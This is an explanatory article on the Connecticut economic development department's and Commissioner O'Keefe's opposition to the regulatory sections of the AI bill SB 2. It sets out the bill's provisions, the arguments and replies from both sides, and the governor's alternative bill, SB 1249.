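# The Connecticut economic development department's opposition to the AI bill SB 2

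## The department, its commissioner and what SB 2 would have required

In 2024 and 2025, Connecticut's Department of Economic and Community Development (DECD), the state agency that promotes business and jobs, argued against the parts of Senate Bill 2 that would have regulated private companies' use of artificial intelligence. Its commissioner, Daniel O'Keefe, supported the parts meant to promote AI in the state and preferred a bill from Governor Ned Lamont. The Senate passed SB 2 in both years, but the House adjourned each time without voting on it. In 2026, the legislature enacted Public Act 26-15, a narrower law on AI and online safety, with the department's support.

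### The department and its commissioner

Much of the department's work is putting state money into businesses and places. Its programmes include the Connecticut Small Business Boost Fund, the Manufacturing Innovation Fund and grants to towns for brownfields (old industrial land that may be polluted), according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Announces Plans To Nominate Daniel O'Keefe as Commissioner* (2023). Other agencies handle consumer protection. O'Keefe acknowledged this in his written testimony on SB 2, quoted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025), where he called protecting consumers "an important public goal" and a matter for the legislature's General Law Committee. His department would not have enforced any of the regulatory part of the bill. The later sections would have given it several new jobs, including running a regulatory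 sandbox, a programme that lets companies test products under state supervision with some rules relaxed.

Before joining state government, O'Keefe was a technology investor for 25 years, most recently as a managing partner of the global investment firm Apax Partners, according to Connecticut DECD's *Meet the DECD Leadership Team*. In July 2023 he became the state's first chief innovation officer. Lamont announced in November 2023 that he would nominate O'Keefe as commissioner, and that O'Keefe would keep the innovation post until the state found a successor. O'Keefe held both posts when he testified in 2025, and the department's leadership page still listed both titles in 2026.

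The House unanimously approved Daniel O'Keefe's confirmation on 25 March 2024, according to *Dan O'Keefe Confirmed as DECD Commissioner* (2024) from CBIA, the state's main business association. A senior Democrat in the Senate, which produced the AI bill he would oppose for two years, praised his experience in technology and high-growth industries in the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Sen. Hartley Welcomes Confirmation of DECD Commissioner Daniel O'Keefe* (2024).

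Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Resolution Confirming the Nomination of Daniel O'Keefe* (2024), O'Keefe serves "at the pleasure of the Governor", and no later than 1 March 2027. Lawmakers could therefore reasonably take the objections in his testimony as the governor's rather than those of an independent expert. *Lamont asks CT agency leaders to resign ahead of third term* (Udoma, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Lamont asked all his commissioners to submit their resignations before his third term and said he expected to reappoint most of them. By 4 December he had accepted at least three. The headline of Pazniokas (2026), *New leaders coming for CT's labor, tax and banking agencies*, named those three agencies, which did not include economic development.

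### How a Connecticut bill passes or dies

Senator James Maroney, a Milford Democrat who co-chairs the General Law Committee, wrote SB 2. He said he became interested in automated decisions while working on the state's 2022 data privacy law, before ChatGPT was released. CT Mirror reported that Senate Democrats made the bill a priority. Lamont and House Speaker Matt Ritter are also Democrats, and O'Keefe had raised money for Barack Obama and Joe Biden, so the dispute was mostly within one party.

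A Connecticut bill starts in a joint committee of senators and representatives, which holds a public hearing, often rewrites the text and then votes on whether to send it to the floor. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the governor. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Bill History* (2025) shows that the General Law Committee approved a rewritten version of SB 2 on 21 March 2025, the Judiciary and Appropriations committees followed in May, and the Senate passed an amended bill on 14 May. The last entry, two days later, is the bill's placement on the House calendar as number 599.

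The Speaker, who leads the House majority, chooses which bills on the calendar get a vote, and any bill still waiting when the session closes dies. Its supporters must then introduce a new bill the next year and go through the committees again. The Speaker can therefore stop a bill he dislikes by not calling it. Ritter had declined to call the 2024 version, and at the time of the February 2025 hearing he was reluctant to call the new one. BillTrack50's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the new bill died on 4 June 2025.

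The governor can veto a bill that both chambers have passed, and it then becomes law only if two thirds of each chamber vote to override him. The prospect of a veto also affects bills before they pass, since a Speaker has little reason to spend the last days of a session on a bill that the governor will probably reject. House members could infer from O'Keefe's testimony what Lamont was likely to do with SB 2.

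### Sections 1–10 of the 2025 bill

O'Keefe's 2025 testimony refers to the version of the bill before the committee on 26 February, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025). Sections 1–10 of that version were the regulatory part, and section 11 was the sandbox. The committee's March 2025 substitute, also titled *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025), kept the numbering of the first ten sections but inserted a new section 11, on advisers from the state's academy of science and engineering, so the sandbox became section 12. Section numbers here follow the February text.

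All of SB 2's regulatory provisions depended on the term "consequential decision", which section 1 defined as a decision with "a legal, material or similarly significant effect" on a consumer in employment, education, lending, housing, insurance, legal services, essential government services or health care. "Consumer" meant any resident of the state, so a job applicant or a tenant counted. A high-risk AI system was one that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making it. Anyone doing business in Connecticut was a developer if they built or substantially modified an AI system, and a deployer if they used a high-risk system in the state. Neither definition had a size threshold.

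The bill's scope depended heavily on the term "substantial factor". It covered any AI-generated prediction or recommendation about a person that served as a basis for the decision and altered the outcome. It excluded a system's output if a person had taken part in the data processing behind it, had "meaningfully considered" the data and had the authority to change the result. Software that scored job applicants and automatically rejected everyone below a cut-off would have been high-risk. If a recruiter worked through the same data and could alter the scores, the employer could have argued that the bill did not apply. The bill left open how much attention counted as meaningful, so a company could have avoided a lot of paperwork by interpreting the exclusion broadly.

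The section also listed technologies that were not high-risk, such as spam filters, spreadsheets, video games and chatbots that answer questions under an acceptable use policy. Most of these exclusions no longer applied once the technology became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Technology that was not a substantial factor was not high-risk anyway, so the list narrowed the bill very little.

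Sections 2–4 were meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the bill defined as any use of an AI system that resulted in unlawful differential treatment or impact against people in a group protected by state or federal law. Because the definition covered only unlawful treatment or impact, it relied on existing discrimination law. The bill added duties of prevention and disclosure but no protected groups. The definition excluded a company's testing of its own system for bias and the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants for the sake of diversity.

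From 1 October 2026, section 2 of SB 2 would have required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination arising from the systems' intended and contracted uses. This legal standard is familiar but vague, and the bill softened it with a rebuttable presumption. If a developer had met the section's specific requirements, a court would have assumed that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

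Those requirements were mostly paperwork. The developer had to give each deployer a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and known harmful ones, a summary of the kinds of training data, an account of how it had tested the system and reduced the risk of discrimination, and guidance on human monitoring. It also had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems on its website. If it learned that a system in use had caused, or had probably caused, discrimination against at least 1,000 consumers, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and the deployers it knew of. It did not have to disclose trade secrets.

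Section 3 of the bill covered integrators, the companies between developer and deployer that build someone else's high-risk system into their own products without modifying it. Integrators owed the same reasonable care. They also needed a binding contract with the developer that specified which of them would supply the documentation.

**Deployers (section 4).** Deployers would have had the longest list of duties, which applied to ordinary businesses as well as technology companies. Besides using reasonable care, a deployer would have needed a written risk management policy and a programme to carry it out. Both had to be reasonable given the deployer's size and complexity, the sensitivity of its data and a recognised standard such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

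The deployer also had to complete an impact assessment for each high-risk system, repeat it at least once a year and do another within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment recorded the following:

- the system's purpose and benefits
- any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it
- the data going in and the outputs coming out
- the measures of performance and the known limitations
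- what the deployer told consumers, and how it monitored the system in use

One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and a similar enough assessment done under another law would also count. A deployer could assign most of this work to the developer by contract, but only if the deployer used the system as intended, did not train it exclusively on its own data, and gave consumers access to the developer's assessment. The system also had to keep learning from a broad range of data.

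Such a contract did not relieve a deployer of its duties to the person affected by a decision. Before using a high-risk system in the decision, the deployer had to tell the person, describe the system in plain language and explain the right to opt out of automated decisions based on personal data. If the decision went against the person, the deployer had to give the principal reasons, including how much the system had contributed and where its data came from. The person could then inspect the data and correct mistakes.

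SB 2 would have allowed an appeal only if the adverse decision was based on inaccurate personal data, and the appeal would have included human review only if that was technically feasible. A rejected tenant who thought the scoring was unfair, but whose data was accurate, would have received an explanation but no right to appeal under this section.

**General-purpose models (section 5).** A general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a chatbot, can perform many different tasks and form part of many different products. Developers of these models would have had to keep technical documentation on training, testing and data sources, review it every year, and maintain a policy for complying with copyright law. They would also have had to give companies that wanted to build on a model enough information to understand its limits. Open-source developers would have been exempt from most of these duties,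 but not from the duty to inform those companies. The March substitute narrowed the section to models that a high-risk system could use, and mainly required their developers to provide the information that deployers needed for their own assessments.

**Disclosure to consumers (sections 6 and 7).** Section 6 would have required any business offering an AI system meant to interact with consumers to make sure they knew they were dealing with AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person. This duty was not limited to high-risk systems. Section 7 would have required developers to mark AI-generated images, audio and video as synthetic, with exceptions for content unlikely to mislead and lighter requirements for art and satire.

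Section 8 mattered in Connecticut, which has a large insurance industry, because it treated insurers as fully compliant if they maintained a written AI programme that met the insurance commissioner's requirements. Banks had a similar exemption if their regulators' rules were at least as strict as the bill's. The section also exempted companies in the sandbox and systems with federal approval, such as those cleared by the Food and Drug Administration. Anyone claiming an exemption had to prove that it applied. Section 9 told the attorney general to set up an education and assistance programme for small businesses by January 2026, nine months before the duties began.

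**Enforcement (section 10).** Only the attorney general could enforce these sections. A violation counted as an unfair trade practice, but the bill ruled out private lawsuits for it. People could still sue under existing discrimination laws. For the first year, the attorney general had to offer 60 days to fix any violation that could be fixed; from October 2027, the attorney general could decide whether to offer that time. A company also had a defence if it found the problem through red-teaming (deliberately probing its own system for failures), fixed it within 60 days, reported the fix with evidence that it had mitigated any harm, and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework.

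The March substitute also tightened some definitions. For example, it removed the detection of student cheating from the list of consequential decisions, and it classed a system as high-risk only if someone intended it to play a substantial part in such a decision. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025) attributes the changes to stakeholder feedback and hearing testimony.

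The Connecticut General Assembly's *Committee Bill No. 2* (2024) also put a developer's duty of reasonable care in section 2, but it set the duty to start in July 2025, and section 7 covered enforcement by the attorney general. The rewritten version, *Substitute Bill No. 2* (2024), moved enforcement to section 9 and let the commissioner of consumer protection bring cases too.

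## Why the department opposed sections 1–10, and the replies

O'Keefe argued against the regulatory sections at the General Law Committee's hearing on 26 February 2025. He filed written testimony and spoke by video from Bengaluru, where he was on a trade mission. Krechevsky (2025), in *Business, industry groups raise concerns about CT's efforts to regulate artificial intelligence*, quotes the written testimony at some length, and CT Mirror quotes his spoken remarks. The committee's report on the bill paraphrases him, and a few of his points appear only in that paraphrase.

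The committee recorded O'Keefe as testifying "to comment" on SB 2, a neutral label, although he objected to ten of its 27 sections. CBIA's *Lawmakers Advance AI Regulatory Bills* (2025) quotes him directly on seizing AI's opportunities while strengthening existing regulations. The quotation matches the committee's paraphrase almost word for word, so he may never have said those words.

### Too early to regulate

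O'Keefe's first argument was that Connecticut should wait. AI is changing fast and nobody understands it well yet, he argued, so rules written now are likely to fit badly. Bad rules would also be expensive because AI has great economic potential. "We're too early here," he told the committee, adding that the bill would send businesses the message that "because we don't understand this yet, you can't innovate here."

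Representative Roland Lemar, the committee's other co-chair, replied that some academic research favours regulating at the start of an industrial revolution, before the new industry becomes entrenched. O'Keefe did not respond. CT Mirror does not identify the research, but a likely reason for regulating early is that by the time legislators understand a technology's harms, companies have built their products and lobbying around the absence of rules. If both men are right, the choice depends on which mistake is easier to undo, regulating too early or too late. SB 2's main duties would not have started until October 2026, so legislators would have had the whole 2026 session to amend them. That favours Lemar, although companies would have had to spend money preparing in the meantime.

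Supporters of regulation often pointed to social media. Consumer Federation of America and three other advocacy groups told legislative leaders in a letter, *S.B. 1249, An Act Addressing Innovations in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that policymakers had waited too long to regulate social media companies and should not repeat the mistake. This analogy does not show that these particular rules were the right ones.

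The strength of the timing argument varies by section. Sections 2–4 covered decisions about jobs, loans and homes that companies were already using software to make. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the hearing that the bill was aimed at hypothetical harms, and Maroney answered, "We are looking at actual harms," citing housing discrimination by AI tools (Miller, 2025, *Tech industry, governor oppose Connecticut AI bias proposal despite changes*). The bill also tied the standard for a deployer's risk policy to the latest version of a recognised framework, so the standard could change without a new statute.

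Section 5, on general-purpose models, was much more open to criticism. The 2024 bill had started with a similar section, which would have made developers adopt copyright policies and describe their training data. Maroney dropped it that year and said of its critics, "I think they're right. I think that may be too soon," according to News From The States' *CT AI bill would set standards, but Lamont remains wary*. The February 2025 bill brought both duties back. O'Keefe could have quoted Maroney, the bill's author, against section 5, but in the published quotations he treats all ten sections alike.

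### The chilling effect

O'Keefe's second argument was that SB 2 would push companies elsewhere, because even careful rules bring costs and uncertainty, and companies can choose where to build and invest. He warned in writing of "an unintended chilling effect for businesses and innovators", and according to the committee, he feared that companies would leave the state instead of complying. Lamont had made a similar argument to reporters a year earlier, saying that AI startups would end up "in Georgia or Texas", according to Fortune (2024).

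The claim that startups would leave Connecticut is the weak step in the department's argument. SB 2's duties applied to anyone doing business in the state, wherever the company had its offices. A developer that moved to Georgia but kept selling hiring software to Connecticut employers would have had the same duties. To escape them, it would have had to give up its Connecticut customers. Some vendors might have done that, and some employers might have stopped using the tools. Chris Davis of CBIA testified that small businesses "may choose not to use beneficial artificial intelligence" because they could not afford to comply. That would be a real loss, but it is a different one from startups moving away.

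According to the committee's report, O'Keefe recounted historical examples of attempted technology bans that had hurt economies, but the report does not name them. Bans are a poor comparison for SB 2. A ban removes a product from the market, whereas SB 2 would have let an employer go on rejecting applicants by software as long as it took reasonable care, did the paperwork and told the applicants. Complying would have made the software more expensive to use, and if the expense were high enough, a five-person firm might have given up on AI altogether, much as it would under a ban. But that argument depends on the size of the expense, and the committee's account of his testimony contains no estimate.

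Another opponent, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, did offer a number, putting the cost of compliance in Connecticut at about $224 million. Even if that is right, it does not show how much investment the state would have lost. CBIA's *Lawmakers Review Sweeping AI Bill* (2025) described how costs might add up for a small employer, saying that one ordinary hiring process could require separate impact assessments for each job board, the salary tool, the résumé reader and even automated interview scheduling. The Connecticut General Assembly's February text does not support a count that high. One assessment could cover a set of comparable systems, and the bill generally excluded software intended for a "narrow procedural task", which probably describes a scheduling tool.

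In *Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2*, Thierer (2025) compared the bill to the EU's AI Act. He blamed EU regulation for Europe having only two of the world's 25 largest digital companies, while the United States had 19. The AI Act was too new to have caused that gap, and Europe differs from the United States in many other ways that affect where technology companies grow.

Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025), in *CT needs genuine intelligence about artificial intelligence policy*, predicted that programmers trained in Connecticut would leave for Georgia because its rules are lighter. They counted nearly 700 AI bills in state legislatures in 2024, of which a little over 100 passed. Their account of business views relied on conversations with investors, technologists and executives, who know the industry but also have an interest in lighter rules.

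Connecticut's own 2022 data privacy law would have been a better test. It put continuing duties on companies, as SB 2 would have, and Connecticut was only the fifth state to pass such a law. If early regulation drives away technology investment, some sign of that might have appeared after the law passed. O'Keefe's published remarks do not mention it. Neither side offered evidence that settles whether SB 2 would have reduced investment, or by how much.

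Supporters replied that clear rules help business. Matthew Wallace, chief executive of VRSim, a Connecticut training company, said the 2024 bill would "foster growth, not inhibit it". In 2025 he told the committee that limiting the required testing to bias kept the extra cost down. Most of his testimony concerned a proposed state AI institute that would support companies like his, so he stood to gain from the bill as a whole. Rock Vitale, founder of another small AI company, told the Hartford Business Journal (2025) that "sensible regulation can actually lead to higher innovation". He had also asked the committee to consider exempting small businesses, which suggests he shared some of the worry about cost.

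Workday's testimony is probably the best evidence on this side. The company sells software for hiring and managing staff, so SB 2 would have regulated its products directly. It supported the bill's framework, including the duty of reasonable care, but asked for changes to the definitions and some developer duties. Thierer's answer to this kind of support was that startups lack the compliance teams that the largest companies have.

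Two other endorsements are weaker than they look:

- **Microsoft and IBM.** Maroney said in 2024 that both had endorsed that year's bill. He said so at a press conference about narrowing it, and he had already removed the general-purpose section that worried large companies most. The 2025 bill had such a section again.
- **The 18 small business owners.** They wrote to Speaker Ritter after the Senate vote in May 2025 and asked for "clarity, not confusion". By then, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Group of small business owners sends letter to CT House Speaker*, the Senate had removed the reference to algorithmic discrimination and exempted health care. The owners were backing a narrower bill than the one O'Keefe had opposed.

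### Existing law and the governor's clause

O'Keefe argued that Connecticut already prohibits fraud and discrimination, that those laws cover the harms SB 2 was meant to prevent, and that building on them would be simpler than adding a second set of rules. He was right that discrimination was already prohibited, and SB 2's definition of algorithmic discrimination relied on that prohibition.

The governor sought to build on existing law through a single clause in SB 1249. Under Section 3 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Addressing Innovations in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), defendants generally could not have defended themselves against a legal claim by arguing that an AI system had committed the act or helped someone commit it. The clause covered all civil and administrative claims, including discrimination, breach of contract, unfair trade practices and practising a profession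 without a licence. For example, a landlord accused of rejecting tenants because of their race could not have used the defence that software had chosen the tenants. Lamont told the committee that the clause would close "any potential loopholes".

There was probably no loophole for the clause to close, so it is hard to count it as strengthening the law. The Consumer Federation of America, which opposed SB 1249, wrote that the point "has never been in doubt". CBIA supported the clause but also described it as a clarification of what the law already required.

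The clause did not apply when a business gave someone access to a generative AI system, such as a chatbot, and clearly disclosed that it was not human. A business in a licensed profession also had to disclose that the chat was not professional advice. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis SB 1249* (2025) interpreted this exception to mean that the use of AI could be a defence in such cases. The text itself only removed the ban on that defence, which would have left a court to decide whether to accept it. On either reading, the exception could have helped companies with chatbots, since they could argue that the legislature must have intended it to have some effect.

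Miller notes that the governor's approach has the advantage of letting residents sue under the state's unfair trade law, while only the attorney general could have enforced SB 2. But residents already had that right, and section 10 of SB 2 left existing claims untouched. The Connecticut Trial Lawyers Association, which supported SB 2, called that provision "essential".

The most difficult testimony for O'Keefe came from another state agency, the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, which handles discrimination complaints under state law and strongly supported SB 2. Its executive director, Tanya Hughes, argued that AI systems need careful and consistent oversight because they learn from data shaped by past discrimination and can repeat it without anyone intending to. She asked for one change, which was to make a definition follow state law instead of federal law. The commission's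 view on whether existing discrimination law works well enough deserves more weight than the economic development department's, because the commission applies that law. However, the committee's summary of her testimony doesn't mention any case that the commission lost or missed because the duties in SB 2 were not in place. Civil rights groups outside government were less satisfied with the bill, and the Connecticut NAACP opposed it unless the committee closed what the NAACP saw as loopholes.

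Existing law lacked a way for people to find out that software had been involved. Thierer argued that the attorney general could deal with AI harms "if they are shown to exist", but someone first has to show that they exist. The Consumer Federation of America's letter cites the health insurer Cigna, which secretly used an algorithm to reject policyholders' claims in bulk. The public learned of this from the news organisation ProPublica.

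### A rejected job applicant under each set of rules

Suppose a woman in Hartford applies for a job, and the employer's software scores every résumé and rejects those below a cut-off. The software misreads her dates and records a five-year job as five months, so her score falls below the cut-off. The table compares her position under existing law with what each bill would have added.

| | Existing law | With SB 1249's clause | With sections 1–10 of SB 2 |
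|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Usually no notice that software is screening her | No change | Notice, a plain description of the system and information on opting out |
| After the rejection | No general right to an explanation | No change | The main reasons, the software's part in them, and the type and source of the data |
| Correcting the dates | No general right to correct them or appeal | No change | A right to see and correct the data, and to appeal, with human review if technically feasible |
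| Claiming discrimination | A complaint or lawsuit under discrimination law | The same, and the employer cannot blame the software | The same, with the explanation as possible evidence |

Existing discrimination law would do little for her, because a misread date is not necessarily discrimination. The governor's clause would not help either, since it matters only once someone has a claim. Under SB 2 she could have had the dates corrected and the decision reconsidered, though the bill did not guarantee her the job. If the employer had ignored its duties, she could not have sued over that and would have had to rely on the attorney general.

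Suppose instead that the software read her résumé correctly but marked her down for three years spent raising children. If that penalty fell mostly on women, it might be unlawful, but under existing law she would have little reason to suspect it. SB 2 would not have let her appeal, because the data was accurate, but it would have required the employer to give her its reasons. She could have taken a reason such as "gap in employment" to the human rights commission or a lawyer. The employer could have withheld trade secrets, but it would have had to tell her that it was doing so and on what basis.

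All of this applied only if the software was a substantial factor in the decision. If the employer had successfully invoked the bill's exclusion for human involvement, the first column would have described her position. SB 1249 also had a gap, because its clause would have covered the résumé scorer but might not have covered a chatbot that interviewed her after disclosing that it was not human.

The law Connecticut enacted in 2026 kept part of this. Its hiring rules require disclosure but not risk assessments, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

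### One per cent of the population

O'Keefe's last argument was that Connecticut is too small to act alone. The state has about 1% of the US population, and companies that sell software across the country want common rules. Acting alone would have little influence on what companies did elsewhere, and it would make Connecticut look hostile to innovation, or in his words, "the only state in the region that resists" it. CBIA quotes him as saying that "Federal standards would be ideal, but absent that, a regional approach" would make the rules more predictable.

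At the hearing, Senate President Martin Looney challenged the federal part of this argument, saying that Donald Trump's election had made federal action impossible for four years. CT Mirror reports that O'Keefe did not disagree. In May 2025 the US House approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which would have ended state rules without replacing them with a federal standard. The Senate removed the ban in July. University at Buffalo's *Proposed 10-year ban on state AI laws would repeat social media mistakes* (2025) quotes the law professor Mark Bartholomew, who wanted Congress to set basic safeguards and let states experiment beyond them. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, later raised the objection to separate state laws again, opposing an amended Connecticut AI bill as part of a "growing and unsustainable patchwork" and saying that the federal government was working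 on a national framework.

That left the regional approach, which was close to what Maroney was already attempting. He co-chaired a multistate group of legislators working on AI bills, and he told the committee that Rhode Island, New York and Massachusetts were considering bills too. A regional standard still needs some state to go first, and O'Keefe did not explain in published remarks how the region would have got started.

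His point that few states had acted was stronger. Virginia's legislature had passed an AI bill by the time of the hearing, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. That left Colorado, which in 2024 had passed a law similar to SB 2. Ritter had already said that "Colorado's not enough".

Colorado's AI law was also a discouraging example. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, warning of a "complex compliance regime", as Thierer's testimony recounts. He, the bill's sponsor and the state's attorney general then promised a task force to fix it. The task force reported "firm disagreement" on several of the main issues. Colorado later postponed the law from February to June 2026. A replacement bill that year, SB26-189, moved from comprehensive risk management towards documentation, notices and rights for the people affected.

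Colorado, the first state to adopt SB 2's model, started rewriting its law before the duties began, which supports O'Keefe's view that the model was not ready. This does not show whether such a law drives companies away, because Colorado's law was not in force for most of this period. It is also relevant to Lemar's side of the argument about timing, since Colorado's legislature was able to reconsider its early law before companies had to follow it.

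## What the department supported: the development sections and the governor's bill

In written testimony that Krechevsky quotes, O'Keefe wrote that sections 11–27 of SB 2 "focus on promoting AI development in Connecticut, an important goal that I support." That description fits about two thirds of the 17 sections. Most of the others concerned the state government's own use of AI, and the last one created a crime.

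### What sections 11–27 contained

The February 2025 text (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025) gave the department five new projects. The largest was the regulatory sandbox in section 11. Section 16 called for a plan for a technology transfer programme to help colleges and universities turn their research into products. Connecticut Innovations, the state's venture investment arm, would have run the programme.

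Section 17 required the department to set up a "confidential computing cluster" so that medical researchers could share health information. The bill did not define the term. Confidential computing usually means processing data in a sealed-off part of a computer's hardware, where even the people operating the machine cannot read it. A hospital could then let researchers analyse patient records without giving them readable copies. The two remaining projects were a symposium for universities, government and the AI industry (section 21) and a "digital twin" of the state's population, a computer model that would simulate the effects of policies and economic shocks (section 26).

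The transfer plan, the cluster and the symposium all had a deadline of 31 December 2025, six months after their sections took effect. The bill provided no new money for the department's work. It required everything except the sandbox to be done "within available appropriations", and the sandbox section included no funding either. The department might have managed a symposium without new money, but probably not a working computing cluster for medical records. Vahid Behzadan, a computer scientist at the University of New Haven who strongly supported these sections, asked the committee to add specific funding for computing infrastructure.

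Section 12 required the Board of Regents for Higher Education to create the Connecticut AI Academy on behalf of Charter Oak State College, the state's public online college. The academy would have offered online courses on AI, including some for people aged 13 to 20 and some for small businesses, with certificates for those who finished. Sections 13 and 14 required the Labor Department to tell everyone who claimed unemployment benefits about the courses, and home visiting programmes for families with young children to tell parents about them.

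Under section 15, the Connecticut Technology Advisory Board would have written a state technology strategy and updated it at least every two years. Four legislative leaders would have appointed its eight voting members. O'Keefe would have been one of three chairs, without a vote. Lamont's budget instead gave the department the job of coordinating AI strategy, with $200,000 in fiscal year 2027 for two new positions (Krechevsky, 2025, *Lamont proposes new AI venture fund*).

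Sections 18–20 changed existing accounts and an advisory committee so that they could support AI training. O'Keefe's description fits the sections from 22 on only loosely. Section 22 required every state agency to study, in consultation with its employees' unions, how generative AI could improve its work. Section 23 confirmed that agencies could try out AI products from Connecticut companies and created three fellowships to help the state adopt AI. Section 25 added yearly staff training to a law under which the Department of Administrative Services lists the AI systems that agencies use and checks them for unlawful discrimination.

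Section 24 is the oddest one for O'Keefe to have endorsed. It set up a working group to study AI and, among other tasks, propose legislation regulating general-purpose AI, which was the subject of section 5, a section he opposed.

Section 27 would have extended the crime of spreading intimate images without consent to include computer-generated images that look like real ones of an identifiable person. Sending such an image to several people online would have been a felony with up to five years in prison, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's April analysis, *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025). The state public defender's office asked the committee to delete the section, arguing that it was vague and open to challenge under the First Amendment.

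### How far the support went

O'Keefe supported the aim of these sections more than their text. He said the department "supports the economic development spirit of Senate Bill 2" and offered to help "refine the language" of certain sections. CT Mirror, paraphrasing his spoken testimony, reports that he called parts of the bill constructive, especially those on training and economic development. The General Assembly committee's report, also a paraphrase, adds that he suggested changes, some of which would have matched the wording to SB 1249.

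None of these accounts lists the changes. SB 1249 had a sandbox section but no academy, advisory board, computing cluster or symposium, so aligning SB 2 with it could have meant rewriting one section or cutting many.

Other parts of the Lamont administration were blunter. Scott Gaul, the state's chief data officer, works in the Office of Policy and Management, the governor's budget and planning agency. He called the sandbox section and the three academy sections "overly prescriptive". He argued that the advisory board was duplicative, that an existing framework for responsible AI covered the working group's job, and that an existing partnership provided AI training for state employees. He asked for privacy protections for the digital twin.

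Gaul may have been thinking of the Connecticut Data Analysis Technology Advisory Board, which already reviews the state's data plan. A strategy covering education, jobs and consumer protection is a much broader task, so the overlap looks partial. According to the committee's summary, he also preferred SB 1249's instructions on how state agencies should study their own use of generative AI, but the General Assembly's text of SB 1249, the governor's bill, has no such instructions. Its data section covers publishing state data for others to use.

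Michelle Gilman, the commissioner of administrative services, objected to section 22, which would have required her department to review the agencies' proposed pilot projects and report on them to the legislature. She argued that this would burden her department and the other agencies, which already had reporting duties, and said she would rather work on data quality.

The Labor Department said that it does not train people directly and so could not put the academy's courses into its programmes. It also warned that the governor's budget did not include money for the notices to benefit claimants. Its commissioner, Danté Bartolomeo, repeated the point about courses in *March 4 2026 General Law Committee SB 5*, when the academy returned in the next year's bill. The Office of Workforce Strategy added that the programme meant to provide the AI training in section 19 had spent its money and more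 or less ended.

State agencies raised concerns about 11 of the 17 sections, counting the public defender's complaint. Several of these objections were about workload, and agencies often resist new work, but the agencies also knew which programmes already existed and which had run out of money. O'Keefe's department would have had at least as much new work as any of these agencies, but his published remarks on SB 2 do not mention the cost.

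### What SB 1249 offered

Lamont's bill was much shorter, with four sections. One was the clause on AI as a legal defence, and the other three dealt with data, a sandbox and investment.

Section 1 required the chief data officer to review the "high value data" that state agencies hold and publish whatever could be useful for AI, by 1 January 2026. Under existing law, high value data includes data that is critical to an agency's work, that the public often requests or that could create economic opportunity. Before publishing the data, officials had to remove or combine personal details where privacy required it. They also had to write policies to keep the data from leading to unlawful discrimination.

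Section 4 created an Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Technology Investment Fund at Connecticut Innovations, which could put up to $50 million into it. Lamont presented it as a fund for start-ups, but the text allowed it to finance the expansion of established companies too. It could invest in any company in Connecticut, or moving significant operations there, that developed, made, used or deployed either technology. Since using AI was enough, an accounting firm that used a chatbot would have qualified. The fund's managers would have had to decide for themselves what counted as an AI investment.

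The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2025) put the cost to Connecticut Innovations at $50.5 million in the first year and at least $500,000 a year afterwards. The note projected no effect on state funds, because Connecticut Innovations gets most of its money from loan repayments, investment returns and fees.

The committee heard SB 1249 on 14 February 2025, twelve days before it heard SB 2. Judging by the passage in CBIA's *AI Legislation Targets Innovation Economy* (2025), O'Keefe's testimony focused on the sandbox. He said that a "straightforward and developer-friendly AI sandbox" would show companies that Connecticut was "open for business" and encourage the state's core industries to build their future there.

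### The two sandboxes compared

Both bills gave the sandbox to O'Keefe's department, but they asked it to do very different things.

| | SB 2, section 11 (February 2025) | SB 1249, section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The department's task | Design, set up and run a sandbox | Write a plan for one and recommend any laws it needs, by 1 January 2026 |
| Whom it had to involve | The chief data officer and the new advisory board; all relevant state agencies for supervision | The commissioners of banking, health strategy, public health and insurance |
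| What it relaxed | Sections 1–10 of SB 2; the text named no other law | State licensing, regulatory or other legal requirements, which the text did not name |
| How companies got in | An application with a risk assessment, a plan to reduce harm and proof of compliance with federal AI law; a decision within 30 days | Left to the plan |
| Length of a test | Up to 36 months, or longer for good cause | Temporary, with no set limit |
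| Reports | Quarterly from each company to the department; yearly from the department to the legislature | The department's recommendations to the governor and legislature; none required from companies |

Krechevsky's article on Lamont's proposal describes the governor's sandbox as serving insurance, finance and health services. Section 2 named no industries, but the commissioners it listed suggest the same focus. Gaul preferred this version because he thought it involved a wider range of stakeholders. It did name more agencies, but all four people to be consulted were state officials, whereas SB 2's advisory board would have had eight members from outside the legislature with experience in technology.

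The most important difference between the sandboxes for O'Keefe's position is which rules each one relaxed. He wanted the legislature to drop sections 1–10 and keep the spirit of the rest. But the only rules that SB 2 expressly lifted for sandbox companies were in those sections. Without them, a company would have had to apply and file quarterly reports without getting any exemption that the bill spelled out. SB 1249 avoided this problem because its wording covered existing state law, which is a good reason for O'Keefe to have wanted the change, whether or not he was behind it.

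Even with sections 1–10 in place, SB 2's sandbox offered less than it seemed to. For its first nine months, a company admitted in January 2026 would have been exempt from duties that had not yet taken effect. The committee's March substitute cut the maximum testing period from 36 months to 18, so without an extension the same company would have left in July 2027. Until October 2027, the attorney general would have had to give every business time to fix any violation that could be fixed, whether or not the business was in the sandbox.

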